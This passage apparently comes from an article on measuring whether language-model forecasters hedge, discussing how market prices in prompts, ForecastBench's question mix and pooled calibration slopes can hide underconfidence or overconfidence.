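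Access to market prices can hide hedging. If a prompt includes a price of 97% and the model repeats it, the forecast will be as well calibrated as the market, whatever the model would have predicted alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this concern about ForecastBench, and cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market's. It argues that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly aggregate prices.

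The better systems don't rely only on market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, the price alone scored 0.096 in Alur and colleagues' tests, while their system scored 0.085 with search and no price, and 0.075 with both. But a price makes calibration easier, which fits Murphy's result that Platt scaling helped Kimi K2.5 about half as much when the system had prices, so researchers who want to know whether a model hedges should test it without prices.

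The mix of questions matters because hedging is visible only when the evidence supports a forecast away from 50%. Murphy found that every method did about as well as chance on ForecastBench's questions about share prices, so moderate forecasts are correct there. Questions about whether violence in a country will increase tenfold, or whether someone will soon develop a particular vaccine, almost always resolve No. When they do, forecasting 5% instead of 0% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025 per question. A hedging model would therefore get a respectable score on a benchmark made up largely of these two types.

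Opposite errors can also cancel out when researchers fit one slope to all questions. Suppose a model assigns 75% to many economic events and to an equal number of political ones. The economic events happen 85% of the time, so the model is underconfident about them, while the political ones happen 65% of the time, so it is overconfident there. Overall, events given 75% happen 75% of the time. The calibration plot would look perfect at that point and no single slope would help, but correcting each category separately would improve the expected Brier score by 0.01.
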